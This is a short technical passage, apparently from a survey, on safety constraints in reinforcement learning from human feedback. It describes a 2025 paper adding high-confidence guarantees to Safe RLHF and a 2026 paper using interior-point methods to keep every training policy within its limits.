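Even with a perfect cost model, a developer can only estimate the average cost from a sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes constraints that hold with high confidence. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy used during training to meet the limits, including the slightly altered policies tried out to collect feedback. It builds on interior-point methods, which start from a strictly safe policy and stay inside the limits, so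 the developer must have such a policy before training begins.
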